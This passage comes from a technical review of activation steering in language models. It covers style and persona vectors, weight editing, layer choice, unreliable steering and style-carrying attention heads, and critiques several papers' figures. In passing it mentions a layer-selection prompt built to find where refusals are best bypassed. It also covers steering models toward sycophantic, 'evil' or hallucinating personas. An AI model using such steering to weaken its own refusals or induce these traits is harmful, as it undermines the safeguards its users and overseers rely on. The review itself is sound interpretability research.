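Readers clearly noticed the steering for every emotion except surprise, but the texts for disgust, fear, anger and surprise became harder to follow above a steering strength of about 0.15 to 0.2. The highest ratings for disgust and fear therefore came from texts that were already losing coherence. Joy was rated more intense at a strength of 0.30 (4.63) than at 0.35.

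Anyone relying only on an automatic classifier might have wrongly concluded that the anger vector was mostly a disgust vector. The classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its disgust score for the same texts rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Human readers also noticed more disgust, but they rated anger at 3.10.

The abstract reports an average correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of quality, but according to the results section, this figure comes from ratings of emotion. Each correlation covers only eight steering strengths, and any two scores that rise steadily with strength will correlate highly. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that classifiers can replace human raters.

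### Editing the weights instead

A steering vector has to be added each time the model runs. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, instead build the change into the model's weights. They ran 10,000 instructions with and without a system prompt for a style, took the mean difference at the last token of each layer, and scaled it to a direction $\hat r$ of length 1. After GPT-4 had compared the directions from different layers, they kept one per style. They then changed every matrix $W$ through which attention and the MLPs write to the residual stream:

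$$W' = W \pm \alpha\,\hat r\hat r^\top W$$

With a minus sign and $\alpha = 1$, the edit is projection removal, so no attention or MLP sub-layer can write anything along $\hat r$. With a plus sign, the edit multiplies whatever they write along $\hat r$ by $1+\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1.2, an addition of 2 becomes 4.4, and an addition of −2 becomes −4.4. A steering vector, by contrast, pushes every activation the same way. The plus-sign edit therefore presumably makes answers more poetic only if the sub-layers already write in the poetic direction on balance, even when nobody asks for poetry.

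Xu and Sheng tested eight styles on Llama-3-8B-Instruct: happy, sad, concise, verbose, poetic, rap, French and Chinese. Other work in this field also treats languages as styles. For example, *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors* (2025) uses vectors to switch languages. GPT-4 rated the quality of each of Xu and Sheng's answers and judged whether it had the right style. The comparison included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

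| Method | Quality, out of 10 | Answers in the right style |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| DPO | 7.71 | 82% |
| Weight edit, strength 1.0 | 5.23 | 45% |
| Weight edit, best strength for each style | 7.13 | 95% |
| Weight edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 96% |

On average, the edit followed the style slightly less well than a system prompt, although the paper claims that it does substantially better. The edit did better for a mixture of pessimistic and poetic styles, at 95% compared with 75%. The best edit strengths were between 1.1 and 1.4. A slightly weaker edit, at 1.0, produced both less style and much worse answers, and the drop in quality is hard to explain.

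The edit also lasted longer than a system prompt in a test with a context limit of 8,192 tokens. The oldest tokens were dropped first, so the prompted model lost its system prompt at about turn 36 and stopped using the style. The edited model kept the style in over 98% of its answers. A developer could also solve this by never dropping the system prompt, but Xu and Sheng didn't test that.

This study uses "the best layer" in an unusual sense, to mean the layer that supplied the direction. The edit itself acts on every layer. The paper doesn't list the chosen layers, and the selection prompt in its appendix is written to find the layer that best bypasses refusals, not the one that best produces a style.

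### Personality traits

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a way to get a steering vector from only a plain-language description of a trait. An automatic procedure collects activations that express the trait and activations that don't, then takes the difference between their averages. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress a trait that training accidentally introduced. Other researchers later built ten such vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

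Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, use the same five traits to study the choice of layer. At each layer, they compute the mean difference in activations between texts that score high and low on a trait. They average these vectors across layers, giving more weight to layers that separate the two groups better, so the final direction isn't specific to any single layer.

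To choose where to add a trait's steering vector, one method injects a very small amount of it at each layer while the model processes neutral prompts, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. The layer with the largest change becomes the fixed layer for that trait. For each new prompt, the method also finds the layer where steering changes the output most. It then steers at both layers, with a weight of 0.8 on the fixed layer and 0.2 on the prompt-specific one.

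This search measures how sensitive the model's output is to changes at each layer, rather than how those changes affect personality. A layer could score highly because any disturbance there changes the next token, even if the answer becomes no more extraverted.

Even so, steering at two layers worked better than steering at one. The researchers had a GPT model rate each trait from 1 to 5, and subtracted the ratings for steering down from the ratings for steering up. The average gaps over the five traits were:

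| Layers steered | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer and per-prompt layer | 2.64 | 2.80 |
| Fixed layer only | 1.47 | 2.06 |
| Per-prompt layer only | 0.98 | 1.60 |

(The paper gives the last figure as 1.8, but its scores for the five traits average 1.6.) Bhandari and colleagues attribute the improvement to combining a stable layer with one that suits the prompt. But they didn't compare this with steering at two fixed layers, so the improvement may come from adding a second layer, whether or not it suits the prompt.

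It is also unclear how much fluency the model lost. The average fluency ratings were mostly above 3.5 out of 5, but the judge prompt labelled as the fluency test in the appendix contains instructions for rating the personality trait.

### Which layers worked best

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) searches for sycophancy layers in three recent models and chooses the layer with the largest total range of admissible steering, counting both directions. The table below lists these results with those of the other studies that report a layer, including the ranges Lu and colleagues found for activation capping.

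| Model | Trait | Layers chosen | Relative depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | Mentioning weddings | 6 of 48 | 0.13 | Turner and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B | Sycophancy | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | *Don't Blame The Preferences* |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Sycophancy | 13 of 32 | 0.41 | *Don't Blame The Preferences* |
| Llama 2 7B | Sycophancy and other behaviours | 13 of 32 | 0.41 | *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* |
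| SmolLM3-3B | Sycophancy | 15 of 36 | 0.42 | *Don't Blame The Preferences* |
| Alpaca-7B | Sentiment, emotion, Shakespearean style | 18–20 of 33 | 0.55–0.61 | Konen and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Default assistant character | 56–71 of 80 | 0.70–0.89 | Lu and colleagues |
| Qwen 3 32B | Default assistant character | 46–53 of 64 | 0.72–0.83 | Lu and colleagues |

The sycophancy results are close, at about 0.4 in four models. The other results in the table are harder to compare because the model, the trait and the definition of "best" all change from study to study. For example, the late layers for the assistant character come from a search for the best balance between safety and ability, and the wedding vector concerns a topic rather than a style.

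### Why middle layers often win

A vector added near the top of the model has little chance to interact with the context. Take the extreme case of adding it after the last layer. If we leave out a final rescaling step, the model multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token:

$$W(h+\alpha v) = Wh + \alpha Wv$$

Adding a steering vector after the final layer raises the scores of some words and lowers others by the same amounts for every prompt. A playful vector would raise the score of "haha" as much in the middle of a chemical formula as after a joke. When researchers add the vector at an earlier layer, later layers can combine it with the subject and grammar of the sentence.

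When steering at an early layer works poorly, the vector is usually the problem. Activations there mostly reflect the current word and its neighbours, so the difference between activations on playful and formal text may capture particular words more than a general style. A change made early also passes through more layers that can overwrite it.

Middle layers often avoid both problems, because the model has already formed the trait and still has enough layers left to act on it. This also fits the early peak for weddings, since a model needs little processing to represent a topic that a single word can name. But a sweep over layers measures only how well steering works at each one, so if steering works badly at an early layer, we can't tell from the sweep whether the vector was poor or later layers overwrote it.

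### Why the best layer may not be where the style arises

Later layers respond only to the sum in the residual stream, so a vector added at layer 20 can change a trait that the model formed at layer 8. Steering can work far from the layer where a trait forms. Turner and colleagues, for example, added a vector at the first layer, before any layer had computed whether the text was about weddings, and the model still wrote about weddings.

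The best layer for steering is also not necessarily the one where probes are most accurate. In Alpaca-7B, Konen and colleagues' probes distinguished positive from negative reviews with an AUC of at least 0.97 from layer 3 onward. Scores this similar give very little help in choosing between those layers. They steered at layers 18 to 20, where the probes were almost perfect and where trained vectors had been most effective in a small preliminary study.

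The choice of layer also depends on what the researcher wants to maximise. *Don't Blame The Preferences* chose layers 12, 13 and 15, although the strongest effects appeared around layer 20 in all three models. At the most responsive layers, steering in either direction seemed to push the score strongly towards less sycophancy, so these layers are no use to someone who wants to turn the trait both up and down.

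Steering strength can also distort comparisons between layers. Activations tend to grow with depth, so a vector of the same length disturbs an early layer more than a late one. A fair search requires tuning the strength separately at each layer and comparing the answers at equal fluency.

### One layer or all of them

Contrastive Activation Addition steers one layer, *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* steers three neighbouring layers (19 to 21), and Diallo and colleagues steer every layer. The steering strengths in these studies aren't comparable because adding the mean difference at every layer counts the same contributions many times. The mean difference at layer 20, for example, already includes what layers 1 to 19 contributed.

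If $d_l$ is the mean difference at layer $l$, and later layers simply pass on what the researcher adds, the total shift after $L$ layers is

$$\lambda\,(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_L)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength. If all 32 vectors were the same, a strength of 0.15 would add up to 4.8 times the mean difference. A strength of 1 at three layers would add up to only 3 times. Real vectors change from layer to layer and later layers react to them, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they help explain why Diallo and colleagues saw texts deteriorate above about 0.15, while Konen and colleagues, who steered three layers, could use strengths of 0.8 to 1.6.

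The case for using many layers is stronger for projection removal. If a researcher removes a direction at layer 15, layer 16 can write it back, perhaps after its attention heads read it from a token the researcher didn't edit. Xu and Sheng's edit avoids this by changing every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

Steering every layer avoids the need to choose one, but it does not show which layers matter. Diallo and colleagues expect a reasonable smaller set of layers to work about as well if the strength is tuned for it. They base this on the earlier work with Alpaca-7B and have not compared the two approaches on the Llama-3 model that their readers judged.

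## Why steering vectors fail on some prompts and traits

Even at a well-chosen layer and strength, a steering vector can do nothing on some prompts and have the opposite of the intended effect on others. An average over all the test prompts hides this. Suppose a researcher tries two vectors for bluntness on ten prompts and measures how far each one shifts the model's preference towards the blunter of two answers:

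| Vector | Shift on the ten prompts | Average shift | Prompts shifted the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1.2 on all ten | 1.2 | 0 |
| Second | +3 on six, 0 on one, −2 on three | 1.2 | 3 |

The averages are the same, but only the first vector is reliable.

### Reversals

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study systematically how steering vectors fail. They used Contrastive Activation Addition on 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them about personality, opinions and attitudes relevant to AI safety. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer that shows the trait, and plotted the difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of the best-fitting line is the "steerability". A negative slope means the vector pushes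 the model away from the trait.

In both models tested, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat, slopes varied widely between questions about the same trait. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, meaning the vector pushed the model's answers the wrong way. A vector unrelated to the trait would also do this on about half of the questions by chance. But in some datasets the slopes formed two clusters, one below zero, which suggests a systematic cause.

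The answer format was part of that cause. Steering worked better when the matching answer was option B on questions about whether the model would accept a change to its goals, and when it was option A on questions about whether the model identifies itself as a language model. The training data had equal numbers of matching answers under A and B, so balancing the letters doesn't solve the problem.

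A poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain most of the failures. Tan and colleagues tried every layer and found that the best one was nearly the same for many datasets, so they used layer 13 throughout for Llama. A layer that works best for many unrelated traits may just be a good place to change the answer to a two-option question, which makes it less informative about individual traits.

The vectors worked reasonably well on prompts with added instructions, but on average less well than on the original prompts. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This limits their usefulness, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

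Traits that were hard to steer in one model were usually hard to steer in the other, so Tan and colleagues attribute steerability mostly to the dataset. But they compared only two models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models in *Steering off Course* and found that results varied substantially.

### What the training pairs predict

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the activations used to produce the vector. The experiments steered Llama-2-7B-chat at layer 13 on 36 datasets, each with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

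Each training pair gives one difference in activations, $\Delta_i$, and the steering vector $d$ is the average of these differences. Braun found that steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, as measured by their average cosine similarity with $d$. It also worked better when the two groups of activations lay far apart along $d$ relative to their spread:

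$$\frac{|m_+-m_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the groups' average positions along the vector, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations.

Suppose four pairs give the differences (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average, which is the steering vector, is (1, 0) because the second coordinates cancel. Each difference has length 3.16, but the steering vector has length only 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.32 with each of them. It moves every activation slightly along the first coordinate, whereas each pair differs mostly along the second.

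Braun's measurements of length show how much cancels out in practice. In the easiest datasets to steer, an individual difference was typically about twice as long as the steering vector. In the hardest, it was more than four times as long. If all the differences have the same length $\ell$, their average cosine similarity with $d$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i\cdot d}{\ell\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{d\cdot d}{\ell\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\lVert d\rVert}{\ell}$$

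The lengths clustered fairly tightly within each dataset, so the average similarity must have been about 0.5 in the easiest datasets and below 0.25 in the hardest. The square of this similarity is the share of the squared change that one common shift explains, which is about a quarter in the easiest datasets and less than a sixteenth in the hardest.

Shorter vectors also change the activations less at the same strength setting, because Braun didn't rescale them. This may explain some of the small average effects, but not the reversals, since shortening a vector doesn't normally reverse its effect.

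Braun concludes that one straight direction is a poor model of the traits that are hard to steer. If different questions require different changes to the activations, no single vector can supply them all. But low agreement could also come from the answer tokens. The two prompts in each training pair end in different tokens, such as A and B, and the token that shows the trait varies from question to question. In the four-pair example, the second coordinate could represent the letter. Averaging would then correctly remove it, and what remained could be a good direction for a trait that has only a small effect on the activations.

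Braun's comparison of seven kinds of training prompt also complicates the explanation. In some of them, an instruction encouraged the trait in one half of each pair and discouraged it in the other. The differences between the halves pointed in such similar directions that, for most datasets, ten pairs gave almost the same vector as the full data, but these vectors steered no more reliably. All the pairs for a trait shared the same instructions, so their wording may have caused the agreement. Directional agreement is therefore useful for comparing traits under one kind of prompt, but increasing it doesn't necessarily improve steering.

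Even in the hardest datasets, other linear classifiers found directions that separated the two groups of activations almost completely. But Braun scored these classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, so this result isn't evidence that the traits have a better direction.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured how strongly geometry predicts success in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

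$$\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{V_++V_-}$$

where $V_+$ and $V_-$ are the variances within the two groups, added up over all the coordinates. The table gives its correlation with steerability, alongside those of two other measures.

| Measure | Range over the six models | With dataset averages removed | With layer averages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
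| Intrinsic dimension of the differences | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The ratio still predicted steerability after dataset averages were removed, so it can help a researcher choose a layer for a given trait without steering at every layer. However, Bhattarai and Alhanai use the same slope as Tan and colleagues, and a longer vector raises both the slope and the ratio, so some of the correlation may reflect the vector's length.

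They also created artificial activations by mixing one known trait direction with many unrelated ones. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction. This suggests that vectors with a low ratio may be poor estimates of a real direction. But the artificial data was built with a single true direction, so the experiment can't show whether real traits have one.

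### Which styles resist steering

All these results come from two-option questions, which reveal little about prose style. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested steering on free text. They built vectors for 36 stylistic preferences, from bullet points to archaic language, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each vector, they tried layers 16 and 20 at several strengths, then kept the setting that expressed the style most strongly while the text remained coherent. A GPT model scored style strength and coherence from 0 to 100.

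Six styles were among the ten most successful in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least successful in both: tweets, screenplays, rhyme, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and conditional expressions. Emojis worked very well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

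Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that affect the whole text and resemble the models' usual output. Rhyme fits this explanation well, because the vector pushes every token the same way, but a rhyme depends mainly on the last word of a line and on which word it has to match. The results for emphatic capitals and screenplay format fit less well, since capitals affect only a few words while a screenplay format shapes the whole text.

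Steering may also have contributed little to some of the successes. The scores measure how strongly a style appears in the steered text, not how much the vector added, and chat models often use bullet points and a formal tone without steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) is better suited to measuring the vector's effect because it tests 53 traits both without steering and at five steering strengths.

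Vectors that worked on short questions also didn't always work as well on longer tasks. When Subbiah and colleagues used the same vectors for emails and summaries, many styles became weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headings carried over poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. These tasks were judged by a different GPT model on a different rating scale, so some of the differences may come from the judging rather than the task.

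### Combining styles

A user may want an email that is both formal and inquisitive. Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways of applying two vectors at once:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove from the second vector the part that lies along the first, then add both. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (3, 4), the second becomes (0, 4).
- **Different layers:** add each vector at a separate layer.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its own best strength and average the results.
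- **Unit norm:** scale both vectors to length 1, average them, and apply one shared strength.

The average style score over the two traits and the coherence score, both out of 100, were:

| Method | Qwen: style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
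| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method of steering for two styles at once expressed them 16 to 40 points less strongly than steering for one at a time. Only the unit-norm methods kept average coherence above 75, the researchers' threshold. One style often dominated the other, but the averages don't show which pairs clashed.

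Orthogonalising the vectors didn't prevent the loss, so their overlap is probably not the only problem. This test is weak, though, because orthogonalising and the tuned mean are both the same as the different-layers method whenever two styles have different best layers.

With four styles, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested traits. For the unit-norm methods, dilution explains at least part of this. The shared strength $\alpha$ was about twice the length of a typical steering vector, and with $n$ styles each one receives a push of $\alpha/n$. Each style gets about one typical vector length with two styles and half that with four. If the vectors are at right angles, the total push also shrinks, to $\alpha/\sqrt n$, which may be why the text became more coherent with more styles.

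*PERSONA* (2026) is more optimistic about combining personality vectors. It found that trait scores rose steadily with steering strength on unseen questions, and it concludes from tests with several traits at once that the vectors act independently. However, average scores can rise steadily even if steering reverses the trait on some questions. Personality traits may also be easier to combine than formats such as rhyme and screenplay, which restrict the same words.

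### When the persona changes

Researchers usually compute trait vectors while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, recomputes vectors for the same traits after prompting the model to adopt other personas, and finds that their directions change. For example, the model represented assertiveness differently depending on the persona. The differences between vectors corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and in how well probes worked. The researchers infer that steering and probes may become less effective as a model moves away from its default character.

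The link to behaviour matters because different vectors can have similar effects. Braun's seven kinds of training prompt produced vectors for the same trait with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but the vectors had similar average success across datasets. Vectors could also differ in direction because of vocabulary. An assertive pirate and an assertive butler use different words, and a vector averaged over either one's replies would partly reflect those words.

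*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a counterexample, a direction that continued to track the preferences of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B as prompts and situations changed those preferences. The direction came from probes trained to predict which of two tasks the models would choose. A persona can therefore change a model's position along a direction without changing the direction itself. Task preferences are not style, though, so formality and assertiveness may work differently.

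If a trait's direction depends on the persona, a claim that the trait is "at layer 16" applies only to the persona, prompts and answer format tested. An assertiveness vector from the default assistant might have no effect at layer 16 when the model plays a pirate, even if the model represents the pirate's assertiveness there in another direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong, 2026) concludes that models compute refusal at one stage and that persona affects whether they express it at a later one. Two experiments could therefore correctly find different layers for refusal if they measure different stages.

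### Can better methods fix the failures?

More training data of the same kind would probably make little difference. In most of Braun's datasets, about 150 pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs. Changing the training prompts didn't help much either. With each of the seven kinds of prompt, steering still moved between 29% and 43% of test questions the wrong way.

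The experiment is too narrow to support Braun's conclusion that better training data can't solve the problem. Its seven kinds of prompt added instructions, examples or answers to the same underlying questions, and every test used the same multiple-choice format. New questions that express the trait more clearly might help, and Tan and colleagues list small or low-quality datasets as one possible reason for failure.

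Computing a separate vector for each persona could help, but a developer would then need to know which persona the model had adopted. This may be difficult, because Lu and colleagues found that models can drift from their default character without being instructed to.

Methods that do more than add one fixed vector have better evidence behind them. In Cheng and Kriegeskorte's counting test, a map that rotated and scaled the activations got the counts right where adding the same vector to all of them did not. The map changes each activation according to its starting point, which traits with conflicting training differences seem to need. But the test concerned the content of an answer, and no one has shown that this kind of map makes a style such as rhyme easier to steer.

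Lu and colleagues' activation capping and Bhandari and colleagues' extra layer for each prompt also adapt to the input. The gains reported for both are averages, so they don't show how many prompts these methods still push the wrong way.

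## Attention heads and neurons that carry style

Most of the steering methods described so far change the residual stream, which contains everything that earlier layers have added. A vector added there may therefore disturb grammar and subject matter as well as style. Izawa and colleagues suspected that this is why strong steering produces nonsense, so they looked for the attention heads that add a persona to the stream. They found three that stand out in each of two models. Other researchers have found signs of style in heads at every layer and in most of the neurons they tested. These results are compatible because a component can respond to style without influencing it much.

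### How strong steering ruins an answer

Izawa and colleagues studied six personas in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (inventing facts), humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist). They computed persona vectors from pairs of opposed system prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

In one example, they gave Qwen a humorous system prompt, asked how to recycle household items, and added the humour vector to the residual stream:

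| Steering strength | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

The prompt had already made the answer funny, so steering at a strength of 1.0 raised humour by only about 3 points and lowered coherence by 33. At 2.5, the answer was mostly the word "like". A passionate answer to another question stayed more coherent, scoring about 85 at a strength of 1.5. In both models, coherence fell faster when steering strengthened a persona than when it suppressed one.

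Standard tests largely failed to detect the collapse. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by less than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the model's prose incoherent. Each answer is a single letter, so a model can do well on MMLU without being able to write a coherent paragraph. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the unsteered model predicts a text, didn't track coherence in Qwen either, since incoherent text such as endless repetition of "like" can be easy to predict.

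The coherence score is also flawed, because the judge's instructions reserve the top score for answers with no hallucinations. The hallucinating persona therefore loses coherence by definition. Three human judges agreed with the model's coherence ratings in about 92% of comparisons, but each comparison paired an answer that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30, a difference most readers could probably see.

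### The layer where persona vectors turn

To find out where a persona enters the residual stream, Izawa and colleagues computed the persona's vector at the input and output of every attention and MLP sub-layer, then compared the directions using cosine similarity. The direction in the residual stream changed gradually in the early layers. It changed sharply after attention layer 20 in Qwen and attention layer 14 in Llama, then stayed nearly constant through the final layer.

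A sharp turn in the persona vector means one layer has added something large in a new direction. If the vector is (3, 0) and a layer adds (0, 4), the result is (3, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original. The (3, 0) was there before the turn, so earlier layers can hold information about the persona even when a later layer turns the vector sharply.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, so the turns occur at relative depths of 0.71 and 0.44. The traits, prompts and method were the same for both models, so the difference is good evidence against a common relative depth for persona.

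As a control, averaged activations from ordinary replies showed no comparable turn at layer 14 in Llama. In Qwen, they showed a weaker version of the same pattern, so some of Qwen's turn may reflect a general change in how the model processes text.

Izawa and colleagues then steered each sub-layer by adding 2.5 times its own persona vector to its output. This strengthened the trait substantially only at the attention layers they had identified, except that hallucination in Qwen responded at layer 19 (relative depth 0.68). Steering the MLP outputs had very little effect. However, sub-layers with longer vectors were steered more strongly, which may explain part of the contrast.

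The persona may not form in these layers, although the paper's title calls them "the source", because attention heads bring in information from other tokens. While the model writes its reply, a head in layer 20 could be fetching a persona that earlier layers had already formed at the system prompt's tokens. Checking which tokens these heads attend to would help to show whether the persona forms in these layers or earlier.

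### The head contribution score

Within an attention layer, Izawa and colleagues scored each head by how much it contributes to that layer's persona vector. For head $i$ in layer $\ell$, the head contribution score is

$$s_{\ell,i}=\big\langle f(o_{\ell,i})\,W^{O}_{\ell,i},\; f(\mathrm{MHA}(h_\ell))\big\rangle$$

Here $o_{\ell,i}$ is the head's output, and $f$ takes the mean difference between persona and neutral replies. The matrix $W^{O}_{\ell,i}$ maps the head's output into the residual stream. $\mathrm{MHA}(h_\ell)$ is the combined output of all the heads in the layer, so $f(\mathrm{MHA}(h_\ell))$ is the persona vector of the whole attention layer. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is large when the head's contribution is long and points the same way as the total.

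Because the layer's output is the sum of its heads' contributions, the scores add up to the squared length of the layer's persona vector:

$$\sum_i s_{\ell,i}=\lVert f(\mathrm{MHA}(h_\ell))\rVert^2$$

Suppose three heads contribute (3, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The total is (4, 2), with a squared length of 20, and the heads score 14, 8 and −2. The last head slightly weakens the persona.

Heads 3, 5 and 28 stood out in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. Llama's three heads scored highly for all the personas. Qwen's three did so for all except hallucination, which relied on heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19. Using cosine similarity instead of the dot product picked out the same heads, so they don't score highly just because their outputs are large. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

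The appendix refers to both a head 0 and a head 32, but Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 heads per layer, so anyone trying to replicate this should check the numbering.

A head can score high even if later layers don't use what it adds to the persona vector. To test whether they do, Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen persona prompts and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20, then also in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU stayed stable. Doing the same in layers 24 and 18 had almost no effect. The fall is good evidence that the model uses these heads, but it came from removing heads in three layers, so it doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that "only three heads" govern persona. Instruction-following held steady only for the removals in layers 20 and 15, which suggests that the heads in layer 19 have other functions too.

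### Steering three heads instead of the whole stream

If the residual stream is the problem, steering only the three heads should give more of the trait for the same loss of coherence. Izawa and colleagues tried many strengths at each site. For every coherence level from 80 upwards, they took the best trait score that a site could reach, and they averaged these scores. When they strengthened a persona from a neutral prompt, the results were:

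| Persona | Qwen: stream after MLP | Qwen: stream after attention | Qwen: three heads | Llama: stream after MLP | Llama: stream after attention | Llama: three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 14.3 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 29.4 |
| Sycophantic | 22.7 | 40.1 | 49.3 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 31.4 |
| Hallucinating | 48.2 | 62.7 | 69.0 | 26.4 | 56.3 | 38.5 |
| Humorous | 17.8 | 29.6 | 60.7 | 25.9 | 42.4 | 66.5 |
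| Loser | 43.1 | 33.7 | 50.7 | 40.4 | 45.6 | 53.8 |
| Passionate | 90.3 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 87.7 | 92.4 | 94.5 |

Head steering had a large advantage for humour and almost none for passion, which every method produced easily. It outperformed steering the stream after the MLP in all twelve comparisons. In Qwen, head steering averaged 57.1, compared with 47.1 for steering the stream after attention. In Llama, the averages were only 52.4 and 51.6, and head steering did worse on evil and hallucination.

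The heads were much better than the stream after the MLP at removing a persona the prompt had asked for. Their suppression scores, where higher is better, averaged 91.6 in Qwen and 94.0 in Llama, compared with 75.3 and 41.5 for the stream. Izawa and colleagues also tried including two heads that work against the persona, hoping to protect coherence. In Llama, this cut the suppression score for evil from 99.9 to 13.2.

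The comparison may favour the heads slightly, because it appears to steer every site at the layer that worked best for attention. For Llama that was layer 14, although the first experiments had followed earlier work and steered the residual stream at layer 16. When head steering strengthened a persona, it also often lowered MMLU and instruction-following scores more than residual steering did. The three heads therefore can't be as separate from factual and instruction-following ability as the removal test suggested.

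Two larger models had no single persona layer. In Gemma-3-12B, steering the attention output worked at layers 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 of 48, or about 38% to 58% of the way through the model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its MLPs for each token, steering worked at layers 27, 32 and 39 of 48, and the best layer depended on the trait. Both models still had individual heads with high scores. Izawa and colleagues suggest that bigger models spread such functions more widely, but these two also differ from the smaller ones in architecture, so size may not be the reason.

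### Heads that respond to style are everywhere

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dressing Up LLM*, selected heads by probing. They collected lines from Shakespeare and from the eighteenth-century Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, and had GPT-4 rewrite each line in modern language with the same meaning. They also had GPT-4 restyle ordinary chatbot answers. They then ran Qwen1.5-14B-Chat on both versions of each text and trained a probe on each head's output at the last token of the reply.

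No layer specialised in style. Every layer had some heads that could distinguish the two versions well and others that could not. This result concerns the style of finished text that the model reads, and archaic spelling alone would make it much easier for a probe to tell the versions apart.

Ma and colleagues then edited the 64 best-probing heads, about 4% of the model's 1,600. For each head, they took the differences between paired outputs and kept the 16 directions, $v_1$ to $v_{16}$, that captured most of the variation. They added $\sum_k \alpha_k v_k$ to the head's output, with

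$$\alpha_k=\lambda(1+\gamma_k)\beta_k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the overall strength, and $\beta_k$ is how far the average style difference extends along direction $k$. The term $\gamma_k$ is the cosine similarity between that direction and the gap from the current output to the target style's average. It ranges from −1 to 1, so the push ranges from zero to twice its usual size.

GPT-4 rated the answers from 0 to 10:

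| Method | Shakespeare | *Dream of the Red Chamber* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with three examples | 8.58 | 7.48 |
| Mean difference added at layers 17–22 | 8.26 | 5.63 |
| One direction in each of 64 heads | 8.60 | 7.64 |
| 16 directions in each of 64 heads, fixed strength | 8.63 | 7.71 |
| 16 directions in each of 64 heads, adaptive strength | 8.85 | 7.96 |

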